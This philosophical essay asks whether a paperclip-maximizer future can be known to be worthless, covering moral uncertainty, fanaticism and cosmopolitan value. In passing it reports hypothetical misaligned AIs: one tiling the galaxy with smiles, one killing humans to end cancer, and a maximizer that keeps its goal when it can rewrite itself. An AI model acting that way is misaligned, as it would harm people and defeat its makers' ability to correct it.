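# Whether paperclips can be ruled out as the value of the future, and the cosmopolitan standard for judging futures

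## What the question asks and where it came from

The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical, highly intelligent agent whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. The example comes from 2003 writing about artificial intelligence, where most discussion concerns what such an agent would do to us. How much its future would be worth is a separate, ethical question. Some writers, most prominently the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that a universe of paperclips would be worth nothing and that we can know this now, without knowing which futures would be best. They add that this judgment does not come from human prejudice, since someone with a generous attitude to strange minds and ways of life would reach it too.

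The question is whether we can rank a galaxy of paperclips below a galaxy of beings whose lives we cannot follow, given that nobody has a complete theory of what makes a future good. A billion years from now, these beings might drift through clouds of gas, spend centuries exchanging magnetic patterns, and break off for reasons no human could work out. They might treat certain patterns in a way that could be reverence or bookkeeping. The other galaxy would consist of paperclips, with nobody to use them.

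Ranking the strange galaxy above the paperclip galaxy, as many people immediately would, requires a judgment about each, and we are much better placed to judge the paperclips. For all we know, the beings in the gas clouds are miserable, and a galaxy of misery would be worse than a galaxy of paperclips, which would merely be worthless. A careful person will therefore claim only that the strange galaxy may well contain something good and that the paperclip galaxy does not. The dispute is mostly about whether we can know that the paperclip galaxy contains nothing good.

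### Value, utility functions and proxy objects

In this debate, "value" is a placeholder for whatever we ought to use to judge how good a future is, and people can use the word before they have settled what that is. Some think it is whatever people would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. Others have a list of familiar goods, such as truth, happiness, love and challenge. A few name one simple thing, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber did when he proposed the compression of sensory information. And some think that claims about what is good are only ever about what particular people happen to want, though they too would rather not become paperclips. All of them can argue about the two galaxies without first agreeing on what value is, but they can easily miss that they may reject the paperclips for different reasons.

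A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an undated page on a website of explanatory articles, has an exact version for this agent: utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are N paperclips, and the first exists for t₁ seconds, the second for t₂ and so on, then up to a constant factor

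U = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N

One paperclip that lasts a billion seconds scores the same as a billion paperclips that last one second each. Nothing else counts, so two galaxies with equal totals tie even if one also contains music. Since the agent cannot be sure what its actions will lead to, it ranks them by the total it expects. It prefers a plan that yields six units for certain to one with an even chance of ten or none, which averages five. An agent without the computing power to consider every possible plan still counts as a paperclip maximizer if, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

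Utility in this sense is different from value. The paperclip galaxy may get the highest possible score on the agent's own utility function, but that score reflects what the agent wants, and we still have to ask whether the galaxy is any good. We also can't count on the agent to adopt a better goal eventually. Arbital points out that a maximizer able to rewrite itself will keep its goal, because an agent with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

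A proxy object is a thing that an agent produces in place of what is valuable, because its goal names that thing. The usual example is smiles. *Paperclip maximizer*, an older entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for rationality and AI, describes an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, which its makers meant as a measure of happiness. The AI ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", a phrase the wiki takes from Yudkowsky. In another of the entry's examples, an AI told to eliminate cancer does so by vaporising every human being. Paperclips are much less closely tied to welfare than smiles are, but both raise the question of whether anything worth having is left once the thing the goal names exists in enormous quantity and what people wanted it for is gone.

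In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, an agent clever enough to convert a galaxy could still want paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Much of the thesis's plausibility comes from that narrow meaning, since a good method of searching for ways to get a thing works whatever the thing is. He allows for exceptions, since a very dim mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if there are objective moral facts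 that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered Yudkowsky's own short version, which includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism here is the view that moral truth by itself would move any sufficiently powerful mind. (Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for the view that a person who judges a thing good thereby has some motivation towards it.) Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

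The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and it implies little about the value of the two galaxies. If it is true, an intelligent maker does not guarantee a good future. If it is false, and no mind capable of filling a galaxy with paperclips could want to, the threat is smaller, but the value of such a galaxy would be the same.

### Two meanings of "paperclip"

Arbital uses "paperclip" as a technical term for a configuration of matter that we would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Someone with a cosmopolitan perspective accepts that unfamiliar beings may have worthwhile lives that we do not yet understand.

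On this definition, "paperclips are worthless" is true by stipulation, like "bachelors are unmarried", so nobody can refute it or learn anything from it about actual wire paperclips. People can still dispute which objects and which futures count as paperclips. The definition doesn't guarantee that any do, since someone who thought every arrangement of matter had some small worth could understand it and reply that nothing fits it.

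The words "we would see as" raise a second problem. That we would judge a thing worthless does not by itself imply that it is worthless. Someone who thinks the cosmopolitan standpoint is the right one for rating futures can infer the second from the first, but someone who doubts this will want to know who "we" are and how long we have had to think about it.

The word "cosmopolitan" matters to Arbital's definition. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a newer version of the wiki entry, omits it and describes an agent that values something humans "would consider almost worthless". This condition is weaker in two ways: "almost" lets in things with a little worth, and the judges are human beings as they are. If human beings are narrow judges, many good things could meet it. The charge of chauvinism is therefore a serious objection to the newer wording. Arbital's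 wording avoids the charge but makes it harder to tell whether any particular thing qualifies.

The literal and technical senses of "paperclips" differ. A galaxy of giant mechanical clocks contains no literal paperclips, but if the clocks are worthless by the cosmopolitan standard, they are paperclips in the technical sense. A galaxy with many literal paperclips may not be worthless, because the technical definition applies to configurations of matter, and a future also includes whoever arranged the matter. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, imagines paperclip-making machines with no central authority to keep them on task. Natural selection would then take over among them. Lasting partnerships and communities might follow, along with something that functions like love or tribal hatred, and perhaps wonder about whether there is accessible iron beyond the solar system. He compares this with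 our own history, in which a process that selected only for replication led to friendship and music. He leaves open whether the machines would have inner lives at all, but it is far from obvious that a generous judge would consider their galaxy worthless.

Some people use "paperclip maximizer" even more loosely. According to a footnote on the Arbital page, those who predict that a badly built AI will become one do not necessarily expect its goal to be as simple as paperclips. They mean that the AI will pursue some goal that is not very close to what humans prefer, and that the outcome will be as worthless to human values as paperclips would be. This broader claim about wrong goals needs its own argument, and one can accept that literal paperclips would be worthless without accepting it.

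### Where the example came from

Nobody has settled who first thought of the paperclip example. The earliest known use seems to be in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, on 11 March 2003. He mentions an intelligence devoted to making paperclips in passing, without introducing the idea, and in the same thread he describes a type of system that is superhumanly effective but not sentient. The lack of sentience affects how much the outcome is worth, because such a system could not enjoy it.

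Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the same example. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer and had it on his website by early August. Conference papers are usually written months before they are presented, so Yudkowsky's lead of about five months does little to show who thought of the example first. The paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky has claimed the example as his own, and in 2023 he offered 200 dollars to anyone who could find a still earlier message that he remembered writing. There is no public sign that anyone did. By June 2004 people on another mailing list, SL4, were treating the idea as established, and Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips" in passing in one message there. The revision history on Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly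 "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that editors of the LessWrong entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky alone.

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses the paperclip example twice. He first offers paperclips as a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and might resist any attempt to alter. Later, he describes a well-meaning team that designs the goal system badly, so that the superintelligence transforms the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. In the next sentence, which is less famous but closer to this report's subject, he warns of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that we might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. If we can mistakenly approve of a bad future, we might also mistakenly reject a good one.

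Yudkowsky turned the example into an argument about value in essays from 2008 and 2009. *Magical Categories* (August 2008) deals with the smiling faces. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008) takes a standard game in which each player does better by betraying the other, and makes the other player a paperclip maximizer so that readers will not sympathize with its winnings. This works only for readers who already think an extra paperclip is worth nothing, whoever receives it. *Value Is Fragile* (January 2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. This is a much larger claim than that paperclips are worthless, and unlike the smaller claim, it invites the suspicion of chauvinism. The Arbital pages, from about 2015 to 2017, supplied the vocabulary for a reply: value as a placeholder, the cosmopolitan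 standpoint, and the technical sense of "paperclip".

Most recently, LessWrong renamed the agent a "squiggle maximizer". Its entry explains that many readers had taken the story to be about people who tell an AI to make paperclips and get what they asked for, a failure that researchers call outer misalignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner misalignment, where people train an AI towards some other goal and its internal processes converge on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The readers' interpretation was understandable, since the 2003 paper does trace the paperclips to a mistake by the designers.

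On Yudkowsky's account, the paperclip shape is an accident. The AI ends up with an effectively random goal, and the most efficient way to satisfy it happens to be a tiny molecular structure that resembles a paperclip. The structure is tiny because, if each object scores one point, an agent with a fixed stock of matter does best by making the smallest object that counts. An ordinary steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms; if a thousand atoms in the right shape also count, the same gram yields about 10¹⁹ paperclips. The argument about value doesn't depend on the objects being tiny, and defenders of the example readily allow that they might be large and intricate.

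The new word, "squiggle", gives a cleaner case to judge because a molecular squiggle has never been useful to anyone. Office paperclips have been, and a reader imagining a galaxy of them may still faintly associate them with that use.

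## How a future can be known to be worthless when the best ones are unknown

A person who cannot say which of a dozen mountains is the highest can still know that none of the beaches is. The case for ruling out paperclips works in much the same way, except that people who disagree about value also disagree about the measure, as if they had never settled what height was. In steps, the argument runs:

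1. One of the credible theories of value is correct.
2. Every credible theory of value puts a paperclip future at or near zero.
3. We can know both of these things without knowing which credible theory is correct, or which future is best by its standard.
4. So we can know that a paperclip future is worthless, or nearly so, without knowing which futures are best.

We can call this the exclusion argument. If its first two premises are true, the paperclip future has a value near zero whichever credible theory is correct, so nobody needs to find out which one is. But premise 1 would be false if the correct theory were one that nobody has thought of, or one that we would accept only after long reflection. Whether premise 2 is true depends heavily on which theories we count as credible.

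Picking out the best future would take far more knowledge than excluding a worthless one. We would need to know which theory is correct, or at least how confident to be in each, and how the leading futures compare with their close rivals. To exclude a future, we need only one rough fact about each theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, starts from a similar thought. If every theory in which you have any confidence condemns one option and permits another, there is something to be said against choosing the first, even if the true theory is one you never considered and the first option is right.

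### The condition stated exactly

Let T be the set of credible theories of value. For each theory V in T, let V(f) be the value of a future f by that theory's standard, and let V* be the value of the best future we could attain, by the same standard. The argument excludes a future p if, for some tiny fraction ε, such as a thousandth,

V(p) ≤ ε · V*  for every V in T.

The fraction is meaningless until each theory has a zero point. On many theories, we can add a constant to every score without changing how the futures compare. If p scores 1 and the best future scores 100, p is at one per cent of the best, but if we add 1,000 to both, p is at 91 per cent. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, sets extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. It defines a best feasible future as any future at least as good as the 99.99th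 percentile of outcomes, on a well-informed view of their probabilities. But it counts an outcome as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity, so to use its zero here we would first have to decide whether a paperclip maximizer is a valuable successor. A universe that contains no life or minds at all is a safer zero.

Any sufficiently bad future meets this condition, including a galaxy of misery. To conclude that a future is worthless rather than worse than worthless, we also need V(p) to be at least −ε · V*.

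A small fraction of the best can still be a lot, though. A participant in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren or neutral when it is neither. Our own world without any harm or pain might be at that level. Forethought calculates that, on theories where value grows in proportion to the resources used, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. With ε at a thousandth, such a theory taken alone would put that society in the same category as the paperclips.

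The condition must hold on every theory in T, so a single theory can keep a flourishing galaxy from being excluded. On a theory with a low ceiling on value, one such galaxy may come close to the best there could be. If all the credible theories were proportional, however, the condition would exclude futures that nobody would call worthless. People who call paperclips worthless usually mean something stronger than the condition requires. They think that a paperclip galaxy has almost nothing good in it, in absolute terms, on any credible theory, and that adding a billion more such galaxies would not help.

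### An example with four theories

The theories and scores below are invented only to show how the reasoning works. Four theories, A to D, rate three strange but promising futures, w, x and y, and a paperclip future. The last column shows the sum of each future's scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. For w, this is 0.4 × 100 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.249 × 30 + 0.001 × 0, or about 51.

| Future | A (credence 0.4) | B (0.35) | C (0.249) | D (0.001) | Expected value |
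|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 51 |
| x | 20 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 47 |
| y | 30 | 20 | 95 | 0 | 43 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

Future w has the highest total, but only narrowly. It beats x exactly when A has more credence than B, so moving 0.03 of credence from A to B puts x ahead, 49.1 to 48.3. One good argument could cause a shift that small. But as long as D has a credence of 0.001, paperclips get 0.1 however we divide the rest among A, B and C, while y always gets at least 19.98. So a person with these beliefs should be quite sure that the paperclip future isn't the best, even though they should be very unsure which future is.

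D still breaks the formal condition, since paperclips are the best option by its standard. Strictly, we can exclude paperclips only by keeping D out of T. D's low credence makes it look harmless in the expected values, but those values assume that one point on D is worth the same as one point on A.

### When a theory has enormous stakes

Multiplying all of D's scores by a million doesn't change its ranking of the four futures or the ratios between its scores, but paperclips now score 100 million on D. Their expected value is 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000, about two thousand times the total for w. A factor of about 510 would have made the two equal.

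MacAskill and colleagues argue that multiplying a theory's scores by a million makes it a different theory, though some philosophers have thought that a theory of value is only its ranking and its proportions, which D and the enlarged D share. Their example is Sophie, who believes that everyone's welfare has value but that the welfare of her family and friends has more. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might decide that her relationships never added any value, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she might decide that she should regard everyone as a brother or sister, so strangers matter more. Either way, she ranks her options identically. But disappointment would be fitting in the first case and perhaps wonder in the second, and more is at stake in every choice if the second view is right. MacAskill and colleagues call the second view an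 amplified version of the first, and hold that there is a distinct amplified theory for every number we might multiply by.

If that's right, asking how much D matters compared with A amounts to asking how to spread our credence over the many versions of D. MacAskill and colleagues would answer this, like other questions in ethics, with theoretical arguments and intuitions about cases. They consider a theory on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what utilitarians think it is worth, and find it clearly implausible. An amplified D should seem at least as implausible. But with a scale factor of a million, any credence in it above about one in two million gives paperclips a higher total than w.

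Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, where a theory that we almost entirely reject determines the result because its stakes are so high. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining one per cent to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so he must not lie. But Doug should also have some slight credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, and the method cannot rank them. The method would also fail in the paperclip case if D gave paperclips infinite value and some equally eccentric theory gave them infinite disvalue.

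MacAskill and colleagues reject the argument that D can't have such high stakes because it would then outweigh everything else. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any decision about the test, but this was no reason to think that the end of the world would be less bad.

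The paperclip case has a better reply. If D might matter a million times more than it seems, so might A, B and C. Suppose the probability of each scale factor doesn't depend on which theory is correct. Then all four theories gain by the same average factor, and w stays about 510 times ahead of paperclips. This reply works only if the average factor is finite. The average is infinite if each doubling of the scale halves its probability, because every doubling then adds the same amount to the average. The reply also fails against someone whose theory includes the high stakes, such as someone who thinks that paperclips are sacred and nothing else compares.

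### Three ways to limit tiny credences

The first remedy is to put a ceiling on value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, tests a rule that converts every score x into 100 · tanh(x/100) before taking the average. This barely changes small scores, but large ones level off towards 100 and never exceed it. The second remedy is to rescale the theories so that none has more influence than our credence in it warrants. Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues favour for theories that we have no other way to compare, rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance across the options.

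| Future | Original D | D times a million | D times a million, with the ceiling | D times a million, normalised by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 51 | 51 | 41 | 1.38 |
| x | 47 | 47 | 40 | 1.32 |
| y | 43 | 43 | 37 | 1.20 |
| Paperclips | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Both remedies rank paperclips last again. Normalisation cancels the factor of a million, because multiplying a theory's scores by a million multiplies their spread by a million too. The last column is in different units from the others, and only its proportions matter.

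Ceilings have drawbacks, however. Baker points out that some seriously held theories have no ceiling. If the value of a world is the total welfare in it, each extra happy person adds as much as the last. Anyone with some credence in that theory cannot simply assume that all value is bounded. Applying the ceiling to the decision instead, as the tanh rule does, hides real differences between high stakes and very high stakes. In one of Baker's cases, a theory with credence 0.49 gives one option 100,000 points, and a theory with credence 0.51 gives the other 10,000. The first option seems better, but both scores convert to about 100, so the rule favors the second. MacAskill and colleagues add that ceilings make present choices depend oddly on how much value the past already contains.

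It also matters what the ceiling applies to. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would have little practical effect, as Forethought argues, because there are probably a great many civilisations elsewhere and ours can change the total only slightly. Even a curve that eventually flattens is almost a straight line over so small a change.

Normalising has the opposite fault, since it ignores differences in stakes even when they are obvious. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the distant poor and in Dudeism, a semi-serious religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. If we normalise, bowling counts as much as famine relief in deciding how this person should spend their time and money. Gustafsson (2022) raises a more formal objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*.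 Methods that avoid comparing value between theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in.

The third remedy is to ignore D because our credence in it is negligible. We could give it a credence of exactly zero, but MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident even for absolutist theories that they firmly reject, because it means being certain that no evidence could ever change our minds. We could also keep the small credence but round it down to zero when we make decisions. One of several objections Baker lists to rounding down is that we would then treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny as a free penny.

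A more promising version drops theories we know to be false, even if we are not absolutely certain they are false. Baker argues that this will not prevent fanaticism in general. If you reject a theory because its scale factor is too high, you would have rejected it just as confidently had the factor been smaller by a ten-millionth, and then the theory might have been true. A belief that could so easily have been wrong is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

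This argument is strong against someone who rejects amplified versions of a plausible theory, but much weaker in the case of D. We reject the amplified D because it treats bent wire as good in itself, as every version of D does, and not because of its scale. If we know that D is false, we know that its amplified versions are false too, and no small change to the factor would make us wrong. So dropping theories known to be false looks like the best of the three remedies for this case, though it does not help with theories such as absolutism, which have had able defenders.

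The formal condition avoids most of this trouble if it holds on every theory we keep, because it compares each future only with the best one by the same theory's standard and never requires weighing a point on A against a point on B. Choosing between good futures does require such weights, and the choice can depend on them. Forethought compares a safe option, with a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant but modest utopia, and a bold one, with a 70 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every theory, the safe option is much better and the bold one is far worse than extinction. Variance normalisation makes the two almost equal, and under a third method, which compares the theories in pairs, the bold option comes out well ahead. A future that every theory rates equal to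 a lifeless universe would remain equal to it under all three methods.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The defence against fanaticism relied on our knowing that D is false, which is very close to knowing that paperclips have no value. This is an obvious reason to be suspicious of the whole argument.

A comment by Yudkowsky on which parts of the paperclip example matter sharpens the suspicion. He wrote that his argument doesn't depend on the objects being small or simple, though they are more likely to be small than chance alone would suggest. Asked for odds, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if their goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. His argument does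 need the claim that nickel squiggles as big as a solar system would be no more valuable than tiny ones, even from a very inclusive standpoint.

The argument therefore depends on an ethical claim, and the physical details of the example only make that claim vivid. The claim is more or less premise 2. If "paperclip" is used in its technical sense, premise 2 is true almost by definition, and the only remaining dispute is whether any real future fits that sense.

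The argument is stronger on the literal sense. We can check premise 2 one theory at a time, and much of the checking doesn't depend on whether we like paperclips. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter has to find out whether anything in the paperclip galaxy can feel. Someone with a list of goods such as love, knowledge and beauty has to find out whether any of them occurs there. The answers could be surprising. If the machines that Arun imagines in *Let's make paperclips!* did form lasting communities, premise 2 would fail for their galaxy even if nobody valued paperclips. A trace of value doesn't necessarily refute the premise, though. In the online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one commenter says such an agent is better than nothing, though far short of the best use of the same resources. If "far short" means a tiny enough fraction, that view is compatible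 with the formal condition.

If our only reason for leaving D out of T, the set of credible theories, is that D favours paperclips, the argument is circular. Ethicists often, and reasonably, treat a theory's absurd verdict on a case as evidence against the theory, but then the case against D is only as strong as our original conviction that paperclips are worthless, and the exclusion argument adds nothing to it. Independent reasons would be better, such as that nobody has offered an argument for D, or that D has no link to anything people have found worth caring about. The second reason won't persuade anyone who suspects that humans are poor judges of value.

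Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmopolitan value*, responds to people who would let artificial minds build whatever civilisation they like, and who suspect that anyone who objects is prejudiced against minds not made of carbon. He has a defender of his own view reply that the two sides want the same things and differ only in their "empirical predictions". On this view, these people would be as horrified as he is if they saw and really understood what a paperclip maximizer did with the universe.

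This is a fair description of some opponents. A person who expects a maximizer's galaxy to be full of strange, contented beings is making a prediction that may be wrong. But the description doesn't fit someone who accepts D, who could know every fact about the galaxy and still be delighted with it. The prediction is also unusual because it includes an ethical verdict, the horror of an observer who understands everything and has a generous outlook. Whether that verdict should count as evidence about value depends on what makes an outlook generous, and on why such an observer's horror should carry more weight than the delight of someone who accepts D.

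## The cosmopolitan standard for judging futures

We can learn little about the value of the paperclip galaxy from an observer's horror at it unless we know what makes the observer a good judge. In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky describes the right sort of judge in three ways, which do not always fit the same person.

The simplest is an attitude. "Cosmopolitan" comes from the Greek for a citizen of the cosmos, and Yudkowsky takes it to suggest a broad standpoint that tolerates people and other entities whose ways seem strange at first. Many eighteenth-century writers used the word similarly, for anyone free of local loyalties and prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) quotes a description from that period of a man "who is nowhere a stranger", but finds little philosophical interest in such uses. This is understandable, since an open-minded person will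 look at the beings in the gas clouds for longer before judging them, but she still needs to know what to look for.

Yudkowsky's next description depends on a possible theory of value, in which what is good depends on our extrapolated volition, meaning what we would want with more knowledge and reflection. If it is right, human beings may now value too little. An alien civilisation could seem almost empty of good things just because we know how to value so few of the events in it. If we understood it, we would see a galaxy "no less to be valued than our own".

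The last description generalises from history and doesn't depend on a theory of value. People have repeatedly met strangers and found their ways repugnant or confusing. Later they brought the strangers into their circle of concern, learned that they had good things of their own, and called the change moral progress. A cosmopolitan accepts that this will happen again.

How much this record proves depends on how closely the old cases resemble the new one. The strangers in the old cases were human beings, with friendships and griefs that the people judging them had failed to notice. As people widened their concern, they also stopped tolerating practices they had once accepted, such as slavery, so the record does not show that whatever repels us now will look fine later. And since most generations approve of their own values, we should expect them to call the changes that led to those values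 progress.

The three descriptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose we study an alien society for a thousand years and its central ritual still revolts us. Under the tolerant attitude, we would leave room for the ritual, and under the lesson from history, we would suspect that we have missed something. But if value is what we would endorse with full understanding, then after so much study our revulsion may be correct.

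### The charge of chauvinism

A critic who has learned from history may hear the old bigotry in a plan to settle in advance what an artificial mind will want. Yudkowsky's defender replies that the critic could not pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that its holders take you for one of them. The defender, too, grew up on science fiction in which humans mistreat friendly AIs. He would be happy with a civilisation of non-organic beings who appreciate their daily lives in ways he could never understand, but he doesn't expect a paperclip maximizer to build one.

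Yudkowsky took a similar view in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he denied that silicon-based intelligence should "forever be the slave of carbon-based intelligence". He wanted a diverse civilisation, and thought we might have to build the first sufficiently advanced AI with goals that specify that outcome.

The critic may be complaining that we underrate strange futures, which the defender answers, or that we have no right to fix another mind's goals, even if we are correct about which futures are good. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a short conference paper by Yudkowsky, takes up the objection that "constraining" our creations is undesirable. In his answer to Edge, he follows Hume in holding that an accurate picture of the world does not by itself supply any goals, so even someone who wants an AI to do its own moral reasoning has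 to define a framework for that reasoning. If so, whoever builds the AI will shape its goals, by design or by accident. That is a good reply to people who object to shaping goals at all, but it doesn't excuse shaping them selfishly, for instance by making a mind that is content to serve us.

### Whether the two sides differ only in their predictions

Some of the disagreement is plainly about what a maximizer would do, as the defender claims. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper Yudkowsky presented in 2011, one commenter disputed a forecast that observation could in principle test. As the commenter understood him, Yudkowsky expected an agent without our love of novelty to explore for a while and then settle into tedious repetition. The commenter thought this made little sense, because learning how best to expand through a galaxy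 would require experiments on an enormous scale, and so take a very long time.

No amount of observation would settle some other disagreements. The online essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes an imaginary world with two humans (Alice and Bob), two chickens and a house. Alice and Bob want the same things. Each would keep 40 per cent of any share of the universe they received, give 40 per cent to the other, and spend 10 per cent on the house and 10 per cent on the chickens. The chickens would keep all of their shares. But Alice thinks a being's say over the future should depend on its intelligence, so she would give each human ten times the say of a chicken, while Bob thinks only the ability to suffer matters, so he would give all four an equal say.

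If Alice makes the rules, each human starts with 10/22 of the universe and each chicken with 1/22. If Bob does, each of the four starts with a quarter. After the humans have passed on their gifts, the shares are:

| Who makes the rules | Each human | Each chicken | The house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Bob | 20% | 27.5% | 5% |

Under Bob's rules, sacrificing a human to save a chicken would be an improvement, which horrifies Alice. Yet the two could agree on every fact about chickens' intelligence and suffering. According to the essay, there is probably no true ratio between the value of a human and that of a chicken for them to discover. If there is none, we must either accept deep conflicts between agents who are all essentially good, or measure goodness by closeness to our own preferences.

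The house gets a share only because Alice and Bob like it, and neither of them thinks it should have a say. Paperclips, too, would get a share only because someone likes them, but the maximizer that makes them might get a say of its own. One rule the author considers gives an equal say to everything that copies itself, on the grounds that "trying" to go on existing is enough. A maximizer that spread by copying its machinery would qualify, and would spend its share on paperclips. Another rule gives a say only to beings that suffer without one, which would exclude a maximizer that feels nothing. Two generous people could know everything about the maximizer and still disagree about which rule to use.

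Yudkowsky's description of the cosmopolitan judge allows for this. He asks her to understand the aliens and also to take "additional steps toward widening our circle of concern". In his speech, the defender mentions only understanding. But a person can learn every fact about a being without coming to care about it more, so the additional steps look like changes in what she values. The defender may be right that most critics would reject the paperclips if they saw them, but he hasn't shown that the two sides differ only in what they predict.

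### Cosmopolitanism among philosophers

Philosophers have argued about cosmopolitanism since the fourth century BCE, when the Cynic Diogenes, asked where he came from, called himself a citizen of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every version shares the vague idea that all human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. Strict cosmopolitans hold that we have no stronger duty to help compatriots than to help anyone else, while moderate ones hold that we also have special duties to compatriots.

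Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, borrows an image from the Stoic philosopher Hierocles. Each of us stands at the centre of a set of circles, with family nearest, then neighbours and countrymen, and finally all humanity, and our task is to draw the circles inwards. She allows us to keep our closer ties. Parents give their own children far more love than they give other people's, but they do not really think their own are morally more important. Likewise, a person could feel bound to put humanity first and still judge that an alien galaxy is worth as much as ours. In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum reports that she has moved away from her earlier claim that duties to all humanity always take precedence, a change one can make without thinking distant lives any less valuable.

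Nussbaum wants students to learn enough about unfamiliar people to recognise shared aims, and she quotes Marcus Aurelius's advice to enter as far as possible into another person's mind. We might try this with the beings in the gas clouds and fail, but a paperclip has no mind to enter, so our judgment of it leaves out nobody's point of view.

In *The expanding circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community, and that concern spread as people used reason to develop this drive into a consciously chosen ethic with an ever wider reach. If he is right, we have a reason to expect concern to keep spreading. But Singer thinks beings qualify for moral concern because they can suffer or enjoy things, so his reason for widening the circle would not extend it to objects that feel nothing.

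These philosophers mostly ask whom we should care about and what we owe them. Yudkowsky wants to rate whole futures, and answers to those questions are not enough for that. A person who cared equally about everyone in two galaxies could not say which galaxy was better until she knew how well their lives went, how to add those lives up, and whether anything besides lives counted. She would also have to compare beings who will exist only if we choose one future over another. A bigot wrongs people who already exist, but it is harder to say whom we would wrong by creating one kind of mind instead of another. We could certainly still underrate the kind we did not create.

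### What the standard leaves unspecified

Cosmopolitans have never agreed on who belongs to the moral community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes early Stoics who counted only the wise and virtuous as citizens of the cosmos, and Roman Stoics who included all human beings because they are rational. Augustine restricted the city of God to those who love God. Kant's moral community included all rational beings, living under moral laws grounded in reason, while others based membership on the capacity for pleasure and pain, a moral sense or the aesthetic imagination. A paperclip maximizer is rational in that it plans very well, but it recognises no moral law, so Kant probably would not have admitted it. Yudkowsky suggests a criterion when he speaks of "fellow sapients" and of beings who appreciate their daily lives, but he does not state one.

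He also does not say how far tolerance should extend to cruelty. A galaxy might have a brilliant culture centred on contests in which a minority of its inhabitants are forced to fight to the death. Respect for strange ways of life would then conflict with concern for the fighters. In *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism* (Yates 2009), an interview, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah sums up his view as "universality plus difference", meaning concern for everybody together with respect for the many legitimate ways to live. His view rules out treating a woman's life as less important than a man's, and he sees no room for dialogue about genocide. For lesser wrongs, he recommends learning what people think they are doing and supporting the local groups who oppose it.

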